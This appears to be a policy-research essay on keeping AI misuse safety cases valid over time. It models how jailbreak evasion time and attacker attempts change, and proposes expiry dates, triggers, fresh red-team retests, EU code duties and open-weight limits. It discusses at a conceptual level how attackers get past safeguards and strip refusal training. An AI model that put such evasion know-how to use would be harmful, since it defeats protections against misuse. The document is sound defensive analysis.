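A developer that can't forecast how fast attackers will improve can still work out how much improvement would invalidate its safety case. To do this, it lets two quantities in the uplift model change over time: the number of attempts per year, a(t), and the time an attacker must spend getting past the safeguards, E(t). The example safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) keeps the number of attempts constant and forecasts the risk only one month ahead. A longer forecast shows how long the case would stay valid if nobody renewed it.

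### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. An attempt takes 60 days of work plus E days of evasion, and anyone who keeps going that long succeeds. Attackers differ in how long they will keep going. The share who last at least x days is e^(−x/60), which makes the average 60 days. Nobody could succeed without the model, so all of the risk is uplift. The expected number of successes per year is then

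R(t) = a(t) × e^(−(60 + E(t))/60)

and the developer's limit is 0.5. At launch there are 10 attempts a year and E is 180 days, so R is 10e^(−4), or about 0.18. R(t) is the rate that would result if conditions stayed as they are at time t. The successes themselves come later, because each attempt takes months.

If attempts grow by 50% a year and the safeguards stay equally hard to evade, the risk reaches the limit after about two and a half years. If E also halves every 12 months, the risk reaches the limit after about five and a half months, and if E halves every six months, after about three months. In that last case, the growth in attempts hardly matters, because holding them at 10 a year would delay reaching the limit by only about two weeks.

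Evasion cost dominates because it is in the exponent. Doubling the attempts doubles the risk, but halving E from 180 days to 90 multiplies it by e^1.5, or about 4.5. To stay within the limit, the developer needs E to be at least

60 × [ln(a/0.5) − 1]

The required evasion time is 120 days for 10 attempts a year, 144 for 15 and 186 for 30, so each doubling of attempts adds about 42 days. Once the safeguards are weak, growth in attempts matters more than a further fall in E. When E is down to 20 days, halving it again raises the risk by only 18%.

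An E of 180 days is also far above anything in the published tests. AISI compared two models, and an expert needed a little over seven hours to find a jailbreak on the better protected one. With an E of one day, the formula gives 3.6 successes a year, about seven times the limit. Novices would take much longer than an expert, and patches would force them to keep finding new jailbreaks, but a developer would have to demonstrate both before using an E of 180 days.

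### A few very persistent attackers

Under the exponential curve, only 1.8% of attackers keep going for the 240 days an attempt takes at launch. Real persistence may be more uneven. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studied a ten-day contest in which people tried to manipulate AI systems. Of the 217 active players, 158 had their first success within an hour of starting a challenge, but 11 took more than a day. If these times had followed an exponential curve with the same share finishing within an hour, practically nobody would have taken more than a day.

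This is weak evidence about persistence, because the recorded times include hours when players slept and the figures leave out everyone who never succeeded. But it is a reason to test a curve with a heavier tail, meaning one with more attackers who persist for a very long time. Suppose the share who last at least x days is (1 + x/60)^(−2). The average is still 60 days, but 4% of attackers now last at least 240 days.

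| | Exponential persistence | Heavier tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes per year at launch | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Time to the limit if attempts grow 50% a year | 2.5 years | 6.6 months |
| The same, with E halving every 12 months | 5.5 months | 2.2 months |
| The same, with E halving every 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| Lowest safe E with 15 attempts a year | 144 days | 209 days |

With the heavier tail, halving E from 180 days to 90 only doubles the risk, because the most persistent attackers would have got through anyway. But the developer starts so close to the limit that every kind of growth uses up the margin sooner. A developer that knows only the average persistence can't tell which column applies to it.

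### An attacker, a date and a margin

To use such a forecast, the developer has to write down which attackers it expects on which date. The case might assume that, as of June 2027, people without specialist training will make up to 15 attempts a year. It could also state their budget. Clymer and colleagues, for example, give their novice less than $30,000.

The description should also include the attackers' tools. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

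If the gap holds, a developer writing in December 2026 should assume that by June or July attackers will have free models about as capable as today's best closed ones. AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. Even so, assuming that the gap will hold is a better starting point for a safety case than assuming that attackers' tools will never improve.

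The case should expire before the forecast risk reaches the limit, early enough for the developer to notice a problem and respond. In the example with E halving every year, the risk reaches the limit in five and a half months. If the developer needs one month to notice a problem and one to respond, the case should expire after three and a half months. The developer must then either show with new measurements that the risk is acceptable or restrict the model. Like the retirement dates for RSA, an expiry date works even if nobody remembers to object.

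A case that lasts longer needs a larger margin at launch. Suppose the developer wants the case to cover six months of use plus the two months for noticing and responding. With the same growth, E has to start at 216 days rather than 180, and the risk at launch has to be 0.10, a fifth of the limit. If E halves every six months instead, it has to start at about 343 days, and the risk at launch has to be about one fortieth of the limit.

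### Triggers, retests and rehearsals

The developer also needs triggers, which are measured values that force a review before the expiry date. A trigger for E has to be higher than the lowest safe value, because E may keep falling while the developer responds. With 15 attempts a year, the lowest safe value is 144 days. If E halves every year, the developer should act when E reaches 162 days, to allow for two months of further decline. If E halves every six months, the trigger should be about 182 days, which is slightly above E's value at launch.

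Other triggers can warn of changes that a red team would miss. These could include a working jailbreak on sale for less than the novice's $30,000 budget, or a rise in blocked requests on the dangerous topic after adjusting for the number of users and any change in the classifier. Another could be a free model that reaches a stated level of ability, since attackers can use it to search for jailbreaks.

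A red team that tests the same system repeatedly gives misleading estimates of how long attacks take. Its members may get faster because they have learned how the system works, or slower because the developer has patched the tricks they know. Clymer and colleagues reduce the slowdown by not training the safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through ordinary patching. A developer can go further by bringing in a fresh team for each retest, with the best tools then available and freedom to adapt its attacks.

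Each new team could also attack a frozen copy of the original model and its safeguards. Because that target never changes, any fall in the time needed to break it must come from the attackers. If the estimate of E falls from 180 days with the first team to 127 days with a comparable team six months later, attackers are improving fast enough to halve E every year. The result for the current system then shows whether the patches have kept up with the attackers. The developer would need several teams each time, because differences in skill between two teams could easily be as large as half a year's progress.

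The developer should also rehearse its response, starting before its staff know there is a problem. A trusted tester could start using an unreported jailbreak while the developer times how long staff take to notice, agree on what to do and restrict access. Noticing may well be the slowest step. Anthropic took eleven months to discover that its contractors were using Claude without the biological classifiers, so a one-month grace period counted from discovery would have started eleven months after the problem did.

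### Safety cases that change during operation

Safety engineers have long complained about "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody opens again after approval. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover a system's whole life, including decisions made before training, such as whether to change the training methods to limit what the model can do with dangerous weapons.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed keeping a safety case current by linking its claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. When an indicator changes, the developer can see which claims depend on it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* develops the idea into a pattern for arguing that a system is still safe after an update. The developer follows a formal procedure for changes, shows that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one,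 keeps the indicators within limits it declared in advance, and dates every piece of evidence.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. Suppose each of five updates reduces E by 8%, which is too little for a red-team test to distinguish from chance. After the fifth, E has fallen from 180 days to 119, just below the lowest safe value for 10 attempts a year, although every update passed. The developer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed minimum.

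The pattern also mainly covers changes that the developer makes. If attackers improve while the model stays the same, no update takes place, and only the indicators can reveal the problem. The paper itself warns that statistical arguments are sensitive to the assumption of stationarity, which is that the process behind the data does not change over time.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that researchers study how to update confidence in a safety case from these indicators. A simple calculation shows what that could look like. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that attackers are improving slowly. If they are, a red team has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in any quarter, and if they are improving fast, a 50% chance. After one quarter with a jailbreak, the developer's confidence should be

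(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 64%

A second such quarter would reduce it to 26%. A first quarter without a jailbreak would have raised it only from 90% to 94%. If the two chances the developer started with are roughly right, a quarter without a jailbreak should therefore change its mind much less than a quarter with one.

### What the EU requires when safeguards weaken

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It can demand documents, commission independent evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google,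 Mistral AI and OpenAI.

That code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must give the AI Office a report that justifies accepting each model's risks, though the chapter doesn't require a safety case by name. Several of their duties match the parts of a safety case described above.

| Part of the case | What signatories must do |
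| --- | --- |
| Margin | Allow for people getting around the safeguards and for models gaining abilities after the assessment |
| Triggers | List the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold |
| Review | Update the report if one of those conditions occurs, after serious incidents or near misses, or if new developments undermine the tests |
| Regular renewal | Update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions |
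| Response | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary |

One exception to the six-month rule comes close to the weakening-adversary assumption. A company can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, even if attackers have changed a great deal. The company would still have to update the report if it had reason to believe its justification no longer held, but it would have to notice this without a scheduled review.

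The code also sets no fixed deadline for a triggered update, only "a reasonable amount of time". Its strict deadlines are for reporting harm. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A universal jailbreak that has caused no known harm doesn't appear to fall under any of these deadlines.

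Companies could close much of this gap themselves, because they write the list of conditions. If a company lists "a red team's results put the evasion cost below 162 days", it has to update the report when that happens. With a vague condition such as "safeguards become ineffective", people could argue about whether it had been met until it was too late. The code requires companies to name the attackers they expect when they protect a model against theft. For jailbreaks, the corresponding measure requires only that safeguards be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", so it would be useful to add a named attacker and a date.

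### How far to trust the numbers

The obvious objection to a forecast like this is that it is falsely precise. In the worked example, the average persistence of 60 days is a guess. At launch, an average of 40 days gives 0.02 successes a year, while an average of 90 days gives 0.69, which is already above the limit. The result varies 28-fold across a range of averages that seems modest for something nobody has measured.

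Experts have the same difficulty. When Murray and colleagues asked specialists how AI would change the risk of a cyberattack, their answers varied much more on the number of attackers and attempts than on the chance of success. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures, but argues that publishing numbers, unlike verbal ratings, lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

Assuming a constant number of attempts means forecasting 0% growth, which is as exact as forecasting 50% and has less evidence behind it. Leaving growth out of the safety case therefore doesn't avoid false precision. It is better to give a range of plausible growth rates. If the case fails anywhere in that range, it needs a larger safety margin or a shorter period of validity.

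Nobody has measured how fast E falls for a fixed set of safeguards, and the measured growth of attackers' tools has been unsteady. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. It's also unclear how either rate would translate into days of evasion.

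A developer can work out how fast attackers would have to improve to break the case, instead of choosing a rate in advance. In the example, if attempts grow by 50% a year and the case has to hold for six months, the case fails if E halves faster than about once every 13 months. Reviewers then only have to judge whether attackers could plausibly improve that fast, which is easier than agreeing on a forecast. If they can't rule it out, the developer has to shorten the period the case covers or strengthen the safeguards.

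Frequent reviews can also cause false alarms. Suppose the safeguards have not weakened, so E is still 180 days, but the red team's estimates of E have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20%. The estimate will fall below a trigger of 162 days in 31% of tests. Withdrawing the model each time would give the company a reason to stop testing.

The first low result should therefore lead to a second test by another team. Both results would be low by chance less than 10% of the time, but about 92% of the time if E had fallen to 120 days. The second test uses up part of the response time, so the developer has to set the trigger higher. If the evidence is a working universal jailbreak instead of a noisy estimate, the developer has no reason to wait for a second test.

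### Published weights

None of this helps much once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. As AISI points out, the developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or patch the model. The EU code tells companies to recall a model if necessary, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users can often remove refusal training easily, which leaves E close to zero. In the worked example, that means 3.7 successes a year from the first day.

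A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained this way resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training by an attacker. The models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool, so a safety case would have to consider what attackers can find elsewhere.

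Filtering looks less durable in models that work with biological sequences instead of text. AISI found in October 2026 that it was effective and selective in protein models, but might not withstand further training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that attackers could quickly restore the missing knowledge in some cases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them, and that language models can help people undo it.

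For published weights, E is therefore the effort needed to restore what the developer removed, and it can only fall as tools improve. Suppose filtering doubles E to 360 days for the model in the example. With attempts growing by 50% a year and E halving every year, the risk reaches the limit after about 15 months instead of five and a half. But the developer can't renew the safeguards before then, as it could with a hosted model. An expiry date would have no effect, because people could keep using their copies after it passed.

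The developer might reply that other free models will offer the same help within 15 months, so its own will no longer add anything. That could be true, but the safety case would then depend on what other companies publish. A more cautious developer could at first offer the model only as a hosted service and have red teams attack private copies of the weights. It would publish the weights only if the measured cost of restoring dangerous abilities was high enough to allow for many years of better tools. The EU code lists delaying publication of the weights as an example of a safety measure.

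Society can also make successful misuse less damaging. Clymer and colleagues note that such measures reduce the expected harm or an attacker's chance of success, without changing how hard the safeguards are to evade. If better defences halved the damage from each success, the developer in the example could accept one success a year instead of 0.5, and the lowest safe E for 10 attempts would fall from 120 days to 78. This protection also works against people who use downloaded models. The developer would need evidence that the defences are already in place, since it can't take the model back if they arrive late.

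### Harms that are faster than the response

Hosted models have a similar problem when an attacker needs only a few answers. Suppose a universal jailbreak suddenly reduces E to zero, and the developer needs 60 days to notice and restore its safeguards. An attacker who then starts a 60-day project can't finish in time. But if the project takes three days, then even if the number of attempts stays at 10 a year, about 1.5 will succeed within the 60 days, which is three times the limit for a whole year.

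A response plan is useful against such a harm only if the developer can respond within the three days. If it can't, the safety case has to show that the safeguards will withstand the strongest attackers expected before the case expires. Continuous testing will reveal when this is no longer true, but possibly only after someone has used the answers.

The other option is to reduce the number of people who can try. If identity checks cut attempts in the 60-day example from ten a year to one, the expected number of successes is 0.37 even when E is zero, which is within the limit. For the three-day project, the expected number would be 0.95, so the checks would have to keep attempts to about one every two years. They would also have to keep working against the stolen keys and pooled accounts that banned users already use.
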